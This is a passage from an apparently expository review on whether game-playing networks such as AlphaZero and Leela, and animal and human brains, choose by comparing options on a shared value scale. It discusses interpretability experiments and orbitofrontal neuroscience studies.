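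Reversing the question, as in the test for assent, distinguishes steering that raises B1's score from steering that only makes the network more likely to name B1. Suppose the researcher asks the evaluator network which of A1 and B1 it would give up, and without steering it names B1 73% of the time. If steering raises B1's score by 1.0, the two options become equally good, and the network should name B1 50% of the time. If steering instead adds 1.0 to the log-odds of naming B1 regardless of the question, the network should name B1 88% of the time.

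## Whether game-playing networks choose moves by their own value estimates

Game-playing networks suit these tests because developers train many of them to output a value as well as a choice. When AlphaZero or Leela plays by its policy output alone, it is less clear whether the choice relies on any evaluation of the moves.

### One network with two outputs

An AlphaZero network takes a position and returns a list of move probabilities p and a value v. A shared body does most of the computation, and both outputs read its final activations. The program learns by playing against itself. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, give the quantity that training minimises as

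L = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a defeat), and π(a) is the probability of move a, based on how often the search visited it. The first term trains the value head to predict results, the second trains the policy output to match the search, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. No term compares p with v. If the policy output puts 95% on a winning move while the value head predicts defeat, the formula penalises the wrong prediction but adds no extra penalty for the disagreement between the two outputs.

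Leela's two outputs run side by side. As Jenner and colleagues describe, the value head compresses the activations of all 64 squares into one vector and converts it into probabilities of a win, a draw and a defeat. The policy head computes two vectors for every square, one for a piece leaving it and one for a piece arriving. The logit of a move from square i to square j is the product of the two:

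logit(i→j) = S(h_i) · T(h_j),

where h_i is the final activation on square i, and S and T are small networks that the head applies to every square. The policy head receives nothing from the value head, so deleting the value head would leave every move probability unchanged. If the policy output relies on an evaluation, that evaluation must be in the shared body or form within the policy head itself.

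Full play works differently. The search program builds a tree of future positions, and at each position it follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. P(s,a) is the move's probability according to the policy output. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. In competition, the program plays the move with the most visits. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, explain that the value head matters more than the policy output. Replacing the value head with a random function would make the program's play almost random, while replacing the policy output with equal probabilities would only somewhat weaken it. A full AlphaZero program therefore compares moves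 by value on one scale, but it does so outside the network.

### Why the policy output tends to agree with values

The policy output learns to match the search's visit counts, and these depend on values. The search always gives the next visit to the move with the highest total in the formula above, so over many visits the totals of the serious candidates become roughly equal. If K is their common level, solving for the number of visits gives

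1 + N(s,a) ≈ c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (K − Q(s,a)).

A move gets more visits if the policy output favours it or if its value is close to K. Suppose two moves have fixed values of 0.5 and 0.3, the policy output gives them 20% and 80%, and c is 2. The better move gets about 45% of the first 100 visits and about 92% of the first 10,000.

With enough search, a network that matched the search's visit counts would usually rank the best move first, whatever it computed internally. Agreement between the policy output and the values of moves is therefore weak evidence that one depends on the other. Disagreement is more informative, provided it comes from the network and not from how researchers measure it.

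### Contradictions in solved games

Grupen and colleagues looked for disagreement in tic-tac-toe, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four, where a computer can calculate the correct values. They turned the value head into a policy of its own by applying it to the position s′_a that follows each legal move a:

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s′_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s′_b)).

They then compared AlphaZero's policy π_p with this one-step value policy using the KL divergence,

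D = Σ_a π_p(a|s) log(π_p(a|s) / π_v(a|s)),

which is zero if the two policies are identical.

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly. But its value estimates had a squared error above 3 in about 4% of all legal positions, where mistaking a certain win for a certain defeat gives an error of 4. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited during training. In some positions, the policy favoured a winning move while the value head predicted defeat. Neumann and Gros found that value errors in Connect Four also grew as positions became rarer, even though the rarer positions were easier for a conventional solver.

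For the two larger games, Grupen and colleagues had a trained AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times, forcing it to choose its least likely moves, and collected endgame positions where its squared value error was above 1. They also trained a modified version that sometimes chose its moves by π_v during training. This version also learned from copies of positions that were rotated, reflected or had the players' pieces swapped. They selected the copies whose values differed most from those of the original positions.

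| Game | Positions | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, modified | Divergence, AlphaZero | Divergence, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

These averages do not describe typical positions, because the researchers selected positions where AlphaZero's values were wrong. The value errors are real, but the divergence is harder to interpret because values only range from −1 to 1, which prevents the one-step value policy from strongly favouring one move. If one of five moves wins and the other four lose, the value policy gives the winning move a probability of only 65%, even with perfect values, and a policy that always plays that move has a divergence of 0.43. If all four legal moves win equally, a policy that always picks the same one has a divergence of 1.39, even though its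 choice is consistent with the values.

A version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions had nearly perfect values in tic-tac-toe, yet the divergence between its policy and its values was higher than the ordinary version's. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accurate values do not guarantee agreement with the policy. A simpler explanation is that any confident policy raises the measured divergence. Dividing the values by a small temperature before applying the exponential would reduce this effect, and counting how often the policy's top move has a lower value than another move would avoid it.

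The policy in this comparison is also based on visit counts, not on the network's own policy output. In tic-tac-toe, a short search can find an immediate win even if the network's value estimate for the position is wrong. The results therefore show that search can hide errors in the value head, as Grupen and colleagues emphasise, but they don't show whether the policy output compares scores.

### Looking ahead along one line

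A network could evaluate a move by working out what follows it. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead this way. They selected about 22,500 chess puzzles, each with one winning line, that Leela solves but a much smaller network does not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

The researchers altered each puzzle's position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential one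 in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

Two further results support the same conclusion. Given the first move's destination, a simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a copy of the network with random weights. Leela also has attention heads that follow the movements of particular pieces, such as rooks. When the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's destination through the heads for the piece that moves there, the log-odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Leela therefore seems to use some of the third move's consequences as well as the move itself.

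Jenner and colleagues' result is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but not that it compares scores. They followed one line per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. Leela could also use the third move through a learned rule, such as favouring sacrifices that open a mating square, without giving the resulting position a value. A test could use pairs of puzzles that share a first move but differ in what the third move wins, such as a pawn or a queen. If Leela scores the outcome, removing information about the third move should lower the first move's log-odds more when the third move wins more.

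### Following two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the patching experiments to positions with two good lines. Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each line's first move a probability of about 50% and the first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares.

Patching the square of line B's first move made Leela more likely to start line A, and patching the square of line A's first move made it more likely to start line B. Patching the square of line B's third move often had the same effect as patching its first. The network therefore holds information about how more than one line continues, and this information affects which move it chooses.

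However, the result does not show that the network compares the two lines before the output. Move probabilities add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the probability of others. If moves A and B each have a probability of 50% and an edit lowers B's logit by 1.0, A's probability rises to 73% even if A's logit doesn't change. Measuring the logits directly would be more informative. If patching line B changed only B's logit, information about the two lines would be combined only in the softmax. If it also changed A's logit, the body or the policy head would have already combined information about both.

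The attention head that carries information from the third move back to the first gives some evidence that the network processes lines separately. Cruz found that when both lines fit the pattern this head responds to, it moves information within each line but not between them. Other parts of the network could still compare the lines.

The components involved also depend on the kind of line. This attention head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. A shared scale could still combine their results, but a score found in mating lines might not transfer to lines that win material. Testing a probe on both kinds of line could check this. Cruz considers it unresolved whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

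### Value features and the policy head

Lin and colleagues examined BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They found two whole-board features, one for very good positions and one for very bad ones, that track Leela's value output fairly well. When the "high value" feature was active, Leela's value output was above 0.8 in 89.9% of cases, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of the positions with values above 0.8. The "low value" feature had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 77.7%.

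Both features are in the last of the network's 15 layers, so only the output heads can use them. They could still affect the policy, but the design of the policy head limits how. Suppose that S and T were linear and that a feature added the same vector u to every square. The logit of a move from i to j would then be

S(h_i)·T(h_j) + S(h_i)·T(u) + S(u)·T(h_j) + S(u)·T(u).

The last term is the same for every move, so it cancels in the softmax. The second term depends only on where the piece starts, and the third only on where it lands. A "high value" feature could therefore make Leela favour certain squares or pieces when it is winning, but the feature does not carry a separate score for each move. This is only an approximation, because the real S and T are not linear. Lin and colleagues did not separately report the effect of the two value features on the policy. Removing them and recording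 the change in every legal move's logit would test whether the policy uses them.

### Separate pathways for different moves

Lin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on Leela's top move overlap little with those that most influence its second choice. The average overlap was about 7%, well above the 0.17% expected by chance, and it rose to 8.39% when the two moves had similar probabilities.

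This is weaker evidence of separate assessment than it seems, because the researchers measured a feature's influence by its effect on move probabilities. A feature that supports one of two leading moves automatically lowers the probability of the other. The lists of features that most support each move would therefore overlap little in almost any network. A feature that raised every logit equally would not appear in either list, because it would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Ranking features by their effects on logits would avoid the first problem, that supporting one move automatically counts against the other.

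The effects of features on each other are better evidence. Lin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured the relative change in later ones. In positions where Leela strongly preferred one move, the average effect was 67.1% between features in the same move's pathway and 1.8% between features in different moves' pathways. Part of this gap may arise simply because different moves can use different squares. In later layers, the important features concentrate on the squares where a move starts and ends, and much of the network's computation takes place within single squares.

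We can interpret these results in two ways. Leela may have separate tactical features for different moves, such as one for a queen's mating square and another for a pawn capture, and each may raise or lower a move's logit by its own rules. Or these features may feed into a common scorer, since the policy head applies the same S and T to every pair of squares. For this shared head to work, features on different squares must have outputs in a compatible form.

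Because the moves share a head, their logits can be compared by how much they influence the choice. As with any softmax policy, though, the logits need not represent how good the moves are. To test whether they do, a researcher could train a probe on capturing moves to predict each move's value from the activations on its start and destination squares, then apply the probe to quiet moves, which capture nothing. The comparison should use moves to which Leela gives similar probabilities, so that the probe cannot succeed just by using information about those probabilities.

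### One feature that changes several moves

The position in which Leela ranked another capture above an immediate checkmate shows that the pathways are not completely separate. This case is unusual because BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. The table gives the logit and probability of each leading move in the original position, after removing White's pawn on g2 from the board, and after removing only the feature that detects that pawn.

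| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen mates on h7 | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
| Pawn captures on g7 | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.3%) | −0.79 (1.2%) |
| Queen captures on d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.6%) | −2.24 (0.3%) |

Removing the feature had nearly the same effect as removing the pawn, which is good evidence that Lin and colleagues identified the feature correctly. Removing the feature also changed all three logits by different amounts. Much of the mating move's gain in probability came from the drop in the other two moves' logits. If only those two logits had changed, its probability would still have risen to about 72%.

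Lin and colleagues think the pawn made Leela overestimate its need to defend. They traced part of the effect through a feature for queen exchanges, whose activation is related to whether the queen is protected. A common scorer that took the pawn into account for every move could respond this way, but so could three separate rules that all use the same fact. The experiment therefore shows that the moves depend on a shared input, but doesn't establish that they share a score.

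Other edits changed how Leela represents the facts that the mating move depends on. The black rook on f7 cannot defend h7 because a knight on g7 blocks it. One feature marks the squares this rook defends, and copying it from g7 to h7 lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 9.3%. White's bishop on d3 does control h7, and three features in different layers carry this information. Blocking their connection between d3 and h7 lowered the probability to 23.4%, while steering strongly against all three lowered it to 0.7%. Leela's choice therefore depends on these tactical facts, but the edits do not show whether it combines them into a value.

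### When the policy and the value head disagree

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) compared the policy output more directly with the network's own values. They applied a method called the logit lens to the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. To see which move the network would choose after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and applied the policy head to what remained.

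The policies became stronger with depth, from an Elo of 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the last. But until the final few layers, their move rankings barely correlated with the final ranking. If the middle layers contain accurate scores for moves, the policy head cannot decode them directly.

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave more than 50% probability to each of its later moves in the winning line once the earlier moves had been played. They then used the value head to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the policy's chosen move. The value head rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of the puzzles.

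In these positions, the policy's top move differs from the one the same network's value head rates highest. This fits the earlier finding that Leela plays better by value than by policy. The puzzles were selected because the policy fails on them, so we can't infer from the figure how often the two outputs disagree in ordinary play. As in value play, the value estimates came from separate runs on the resulting positions, so the network may not have computed them when it chose its move.

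### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether these failures happened because look-ahead had stopped working. They repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues and found similar patterns. The third move's destination still mattered more than most other squares, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They then selected puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the single attention weight that links the third move to the first took the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles.

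The network therefore often used the correct continuation, but something else outweighed it. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the MLP that follows changed the ranking. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured how each layer's policy changed concepts such as king safety and threats, using the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. For a concept c, the preference of a layer is

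Δc = Σ_m π(m) [c(s′_m) − c(s)],

the average change in c if the layer's policy chose the move. Earlier layers favoured attacking concepts, and later layers put more weight on the safety of Leela's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

Steering Leela's layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats raised the share of puzzles it solved from 88.6% to about 92.4% in a general set of 10,000. With one setting, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less.

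Sandmann and colleagues conclude that preferences for safety override the solutions found by look-ahead. Their steering experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they chose the steering direction by calculating which change in activations would make the final policy choose less cautious moves. That direction may not match anything the network uses to represent safety. Puzzles also reward bold moves, so a general push towards boldness should help even where look-ahead found no solution. Consistent with this explanation, the same steering led the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had previously solved.

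The training target does not explain the errors on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The last layer moved the policy away from this target in 77.5% of the puzzles. But the layer also raised Leela's playing strength by about 600 Elo points, so its changes to the policy must be useful in most positions.

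An override could still result from comparing moves on one scale. For example, a hand-written evaluation function might subtract too many points for an exposed king and so score a good sacrifice too low. Or a separate rule could favour quiet moves whatever the sacrifice gains. The final logits cannot be accurate values in the 45.6% of forgotten puzzles where the winning line ends in checkmate, just as they cannot be in the mate-in-one position. Varying the reward while keeping the danger constant would help separate these explanations. If safety is one term in a shared score, Leela should take a given risk once the gain is large enough, whereas under a separate rule the size of the gain should make little difference.

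## How a value signal was identified in monkeys choosing between juices

Neuroscientists have followed similar steps to identify a score in the brain, most famously in monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School reported that neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex encode the values of the juices. According to WashU Medicine, they could not yet show that these neurons influence the choice. Later stimulation experiments showed that they do, but rats chose just as well with parts of this region switched off.

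### The exchange rate between two juices

On each trial, a monkey chose between some amount of juice A and some amount of juice B, where A is the juice it prefers when the amounts are equal. The researchers varied the amounts to find the indifference point, the ratio at which the monkey picks each juice half the time. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, calculate this point by fitting a curve to the choices. Without its term for the order of the offers, the curve is

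P(B) = Φ(η · log(q_B / (ρ · q_A))),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The indifference point is ρ, and η measures how sharply the choices change around it.

Suppose that ρ is 3 and η is 4 for some monkey. The curve then gives these probabilities when the alternative is one drop of A:

| Drops of B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing B | under 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 88% | 99.7% |

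One drop of A is worth three drops of B to this monkey. If we measure value in drops of B, two drops of A are worth 6 and four drops of B are worth 4, so we can place every offer on one scale. The calculation assumes that value is proportional to amount.

An indifference point is weak evidence of an internal score, because any animal that switches from A to B as the amount of B grows has one, however it makes the choice. A third juice allows a stricter test. If one drop of A is worth three drops of B, and one drop of B is worth two drops of C, a shared scale requires one drop of A to be worth six drops of C. This is equivalent to the additivity test, since multiplying ratios adds their logarithms. But *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) accepts that behaviour alone cannot verify that brains compute and compare values.

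### Three kinds of cell

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded the firing rates of single neurons while the monkeys chose. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three types of cell they found:

- Offer-value cells encode the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey picks it.
- Chosen-value cells encode the value of whichever juice the monkey picks.
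- Chosen-juice cells, which the early papers call taste cells, encode only which juice the monkey picks.

Offer-value cells are the candidates for a score because a decision depends on the values of both options. The other two types reflect the result of the decision.

To find out what a cell encodes, the researchers compared its firing rate with many candidate variables and looked for the few that best explained the whole population. The rivals included the value of the rejected juice, the difference between the two values and their total. With an indifference point of 3, four offers are enough to separate several of these variables:

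| Offer | Usual choice | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen value | Drops chosen | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 drops of A or 4 of B | A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

A chosen-value cell should fire equally when the monkey takes two drops of A (second row) and six drops of B (last row), because both are worth 6, whereas a cell that tracks the amount of liquid should respond very differently. An offer-value cell for A should fire equally in the first, third and last rows, even though the monkey rejects A in two of them.

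The three variables explained the population's activity significantly better than the alternatives did, but some cells may also encode other variables. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two pictures in succession, each representing a value. When the second picture appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values. Comparing values produces a difference, so this result is consistent with a region that compares values as well as with one that stores them.

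The cells' responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it, so the cells are unlikely to encode a tendency to look one way. The equivalent test for a language model is to swap the order of the options. The amounts of juice in these tasks also change unpredictably from trial to trial, which makes slow drift a less likely explanation than it was for action-value neurons in the striatum.

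### Separating value from quantity

In the juice task, an offer-value cell could encode either the value of a juice or the number of drops. Within a session, the value of juice A is the number of drops of A multiplied by a constant, so the two kinds of cell would behave identically. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change what a juice is worth without changing the amount.

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex during multicomponent economic choice*, had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards each. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, they tired of some faster than others, and their choices shifted accordingly. Responses in orbitofrontal cortex followed the change in value, even though the rewards themselves had not changed. A general loss of thirst or motivation would not explain this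 well, because it should lower the value of all the rewards together.

Other experiments varied more than the type and amount of juice. In work that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, a larger reward and a longer delay changed firing in opposite directions, as expected if both affect a single value. Other neurons tracked the trade-off between the amount of juice and the effort to get it. Male monkeys also gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and neurons encoded the value implied by that trade. A signal that covers both juice and pictures is better evidence of a shared scale than one that covers only two juices.

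### Changing the alternative

In a study published online in December 2007 and in print in 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that neurons encoding the value of one juice respond the same way whatever the alternative is, a property they called menu invariance. A brain that only compared options in pairs might have no such fixed response to a juice. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains menu invariance with a restaurant menu, where such a neuron would respond equally to steak whether the other dish was salmon or lobster.

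Choices that follow menu-invariant values must be transitive, apart from random errors, because no fixed set of values can explain a preference cycle. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that behavioural economists can design choices that reliably violate transitivity, so menu invariance may not hold in some conditions.

The result is evidence against pairwise comparison without standing scores, but it doesn't establish a shared scale. The rule network in the four-option example stores sizes that are also menu-invariant, but it never uses them to compare an A with a B.

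Offer-value cells also adjust how many spikes they fire per unit of value to suit the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that a cell's firing rate rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range. For example, suppose that a cell's firing rate rises by 12 spikes per second from the bottom of the range to the top. Each unit of value then adds two spikes per second if the juice's value runs from 0 to 6, but only one if it runs from 0 to 12.

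Equal firing rates therefore don't always mean equal value. Six extra spikes per second would represent a value of 3 for the juice with the narrow range and 6 for the juice with the wide range. A circuit that compared the raw firing rates would favour the juice with the narrow range. But changing the ranges did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some later part of the decision circuit must correct for the range. If the monkeys have a shared scale, it depends on that correction as well as on the offer-value cells.

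This is a biological version of the slope problem in transfer tests, and it would affect any probe fitted to a neuron's firing in one session and used in another.

### Stimulating the value cells

None of these recordings shows that the cells affect the choice. Values could also guide learning, attention or emotion, according to the laboratory's summary at Washington University in St. Louis. If offer-value cells drive decisions, random fluctuations in their activity should correlate with random changes in the choice. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions*, explain that this correlation is small. It is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how strongly a cell influences the decision and on how much its fluctuations resemble those of other cells.

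Electrical stimulation is a more direct test, but a current excites all the neurons near the electrode. This is less of a problem in the brain area that processes visual motion, where neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction, so a weak current can bias a monkey towards seeing that direction. But in orbitofrontal cortex, neurons for different juices lie close together, so stimulation should raise the apparent value of both juices on offer.

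Range adaptation lets us predict how the current should affect the monkey's choices. Suppose the current adds one spike per second to every offer-value cell. If A's values run from 0 to 12 and B's from 0 to 6, the extra spike adds 1.0 to the apparent value of A and 0.5 to that of B. One drop of A now seems worth 4.0 instead of 3.0, and the monkey is indifferent between it and 3.5 drops of B instead of 3. With the ranges swapped, the indifference point falls to 2.5 drops. With equal ranges, the two effects cancel and the indifference point stays at 3. Stimulation should therefore favour whichever juice has the wider range of values.

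The 2020 stimulation study found a range-dependent bias of this kind. The researchers applied currents of 25, 50 and 125 microamperes (millionths of an ampere) while the monkey viewed either the first or the second of two successive offers. Stimulation also changed the monkeys' tendency to favour the first or the second offer. Biases appeared at every current, but in different forms. The researchers attribute both biases to increased activity in offer-value cells.

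The range-dependent bias is stronger evidence than a simple change in choices would be. A current that distracted the monkey or pushed its eyes to one side should not favour the juice with the wider range. The way the cells encode value predicts this bias, so observing it links the current's effect to the value signal. Most steering experiments on language models lack such a prediction.

### Disrupting the comparison

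At 125 microamperes, stimulation also made the monkeys' choices more variable when it came during the second offer, but not during the first. A monkey can compare two offers only after it has seen both, so the current might have disrupted the comparison. But such a strong current can also affect nearby nerve fibres, so the disruption could have happened in another part of the brain.

Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamperes. Two monkeys made about 400 choices per session, with stimulation on half of the trials in which they had a real choice. The researchers set the juice amounts so that the first offer alone usually did not determine which juice the monkey would pick.

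| Measure | Current during first offer (49 sessions) | Current during second offer (42 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference point (ρ) | No systematic change | No systematic change |
| Bias towards the first or second offer | Marginal increase (p = 0.02) | No systematic change |
| Steepness of the choice curve (η) | No significant change | Significant fall |

The fall in steepness means the monkeys chose less consistently, but how much they liked each juice on average did not change. If η fell from 4 to 3 in the earlier example, the probability of choosing four drops of B over one drop of A would fall from 88% to 81%, and the probability of choosing two drops of B would rise from 5% to 11%. The indifference point would still be three drops.

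Ballesta and colleagues considered three causes of more variable choices: noisier values, a noisier comparison and a disrupted movement. They argue against the third because orbitofrontal cortex contains no movement signals and such a weak current is unlikely to spread beyond it. Response times and error rates did not change, so the monkeys had not lost interest. The current also did not make them repeat their previous choice or favour one side more often.

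The possibility that the current made the values noisier is harder to rule out. Ballesta and colleagues argue against it by pointing to the absence of a bias, but noise could flatten the choice curve without shifting it if the current made the second offer seem slightly better on some trials and slightly worse on others. A stronger argument is that the same current did not flatten the curve when applied during the first offer, when the monkey was also working out a value, and more sessions tested the first offer. This argument assumes that noise in the first value would last until the second offer appeared. The evidence that orbitofrontal cortex compares the values is therefore good, but less direct than the evidence that its value signals can bias a choice.

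### Switching the region off in rats

Stimulation shows that a signal can change a choice, but not that the brain needs the signal to choose. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) studied this question in rats in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, using a task modelled on the monkey experiments. The rats chose between food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets, and each session included 11 different offers of two flavours.

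Before they silenced anything, the researchers confirmed that the rats chose much as the monkeys did. Indifference points ranged from 1:1 to more than 8:1, stayed stable between sessions and were consistent across pairs that shared a flavour. The researchers had already silenced the lateral (outer) part of orbitofrontal cortex without affecting these choices. In 2018 they silenced the medial (inner) part, which human imaging studies had linked to a common currency.

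To do so, they gave neurons in this area a protein that suppresses their activity when exposed to light. On half of the trials, they shone a laser through implanted fibres, starting at the signal that began the trial and stopping when the rat touched a screen. In control sessions, a blocked cable kept the light from reaching the brain.

Losing the area could have changed a rat's choices in two ways. If the area supplied the value of each flavour and other areas handled the number of pellets, a rat without it might pick the option with more pellets, which would move the indifference point towards 1:1. If the area made the values more precise, losing it would flatten the choice curve.

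Neither change appeared in 50 pairs of sessions with six rats. The average indifference point was about 1.65 whether the laser was on or off, and the test could have detected a change of about a tenth. In the 31 pairs of sessions with stronger preferences, the average was 2.03 with the laser off and 2.04 with it on. The steepness of the curve changed by about 1%, well within the margin of error. The rats' preferences also remained transitive across pairs of flavours.

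Silencing the medial area did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in another task, in which they had to work harder for each successive reward. In the earlier study, silencing the lateral area had also impaired the way rats adjust their response to a food cue after the food loses value. It is therefore hard to dismiss either result as a failed inactivation. However, each experiment left the other part of orbitofrontal cortex working, and that part could have compensated for the silenced one.

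### Why stimulation and inactivation might disagree

Differences between species are one possible explanation. In 2011, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai noted that separate neurons in rodents encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, while single neurons in monkeys combine such features. Rodent neurons also respond to location. The region called orbitofrontal cortex in rodents may not correspond closely to the one in monkeys.

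But results differ between rats and mice. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), mice chose between juices while researchers inactivated orbitofrontal cortex by exciting its inhibitory neurons. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice's choices became more variable because the animals fell back on simple strategies, such as repeating the last choice or licking on one side. Recordings confirmed that the method had a large effect on the region's activity, so the strength or extent of the inactivation may explain some of the difference between mice and rats.

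Training may matter more than species. The rats had weeks of practice with the same flavours and a warm-up session with each pair. Gardner and colleagues cite other work suggesting that animals do not generally need lateral orbitofrontal cortex for established choices. They could still need it when working out how much they like something, or when their preferences change.

Lesions in monkeys fit this explanation. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, monkeys with damage to central orbitofrontal cortex keep their basic food preferences, but eating their fill of one food has much less effect on what they choose next. The lateral inactivation in rats similarly spared established choices but impaired the response to a loss of value. Both species may therefore need the region mainly to update values. This doesn't weaken the stimulation results, because a signal can affect choices even if the brain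 could make them without it.

Gardner and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that several overlapping neural circuits support economic choice. Other regions could contribute. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* lists studies that found neurons encoding the values of offered and chosen goods in many parts of the brain.

The rats kept the same exchange rates between flavours, so any backup would have to preserve those rates, which the mice's simple strategies would not do. Another region could hold a similar set of values, or the rats could have memorised an answer for each familiar offer. Testing new combinations of amounts helps to separate these possibilities, since a memorised answer does not cover an offer the rat has never seen.

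Researchers have not settled on one account of what orbitofrontal cortex does. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) treats the value theory as one of several competing theories. It also reports that the cell types found in monkeys are sufficient to generate value-based decisions. Models of a circuit built from those cells can show that the circuit would produce such decisions, but not that an animal depends on it.

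The inactivation results in rats leave most of the identification in monkeys intact. The researchers fixed the exchange rate from choices before they interpreted the neurons, separated value from quantity and from the chosen outcome, and correctly predicted how the effect of stimulation would depend on the range of values. The rat results do call into question the inference that a signal is necessary for a choice because it can change that choice. Gilg and colleagues had the same problem in Gemma, where steering along the preference direction changed most choices but removing the direction changed almost none. In both cases, the missing experiment is to silence the suspected backups together with the original signal and check whether the exchange rates persist.

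## Whether the human brain values different goods on one scale

The monkeys mostly chose between juices. People often choose between goods with much less in common, such as a meal and a film, so their choices are a harder test of a shared scale. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue about three millimetres across, each containing many neurons. The debate centres on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low on the inner side of the frontal lobes that includes the medial part of orbitofrontal cortex.

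Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, reviewed this work and named part of the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex as the main area that represents value on a common scale. Researchers have supported this view with three kinds of result:

- Activity in one region rises with the value of several kinds of good.
- A decoder, which is a probe for brain activity, learns to read the value of one kind of good and then predicts the value of another.
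- Activity matches the rate at which a person trades one good for another.

Overlap in one region is much weaker evidence for a shared scale than the other two. Suppose a region has two voxels. Each extra euro of a snack's value adds 2 units of activity to the left voxel, and each extra euro of a book's value adds 2 units to the right one. The region's average activity rises by 1 unit per euro for both goods, even though different voxels encode their values. A decoder trained on snacks would use only the left voxel, so it couldn't predict the value of books.

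If both goods affected the left voxel, the decoder would work for both. It could still overrate every book by the same amount, which is the offset problem from transfer tests. We could detect this only from the person's trades between snacks and books.

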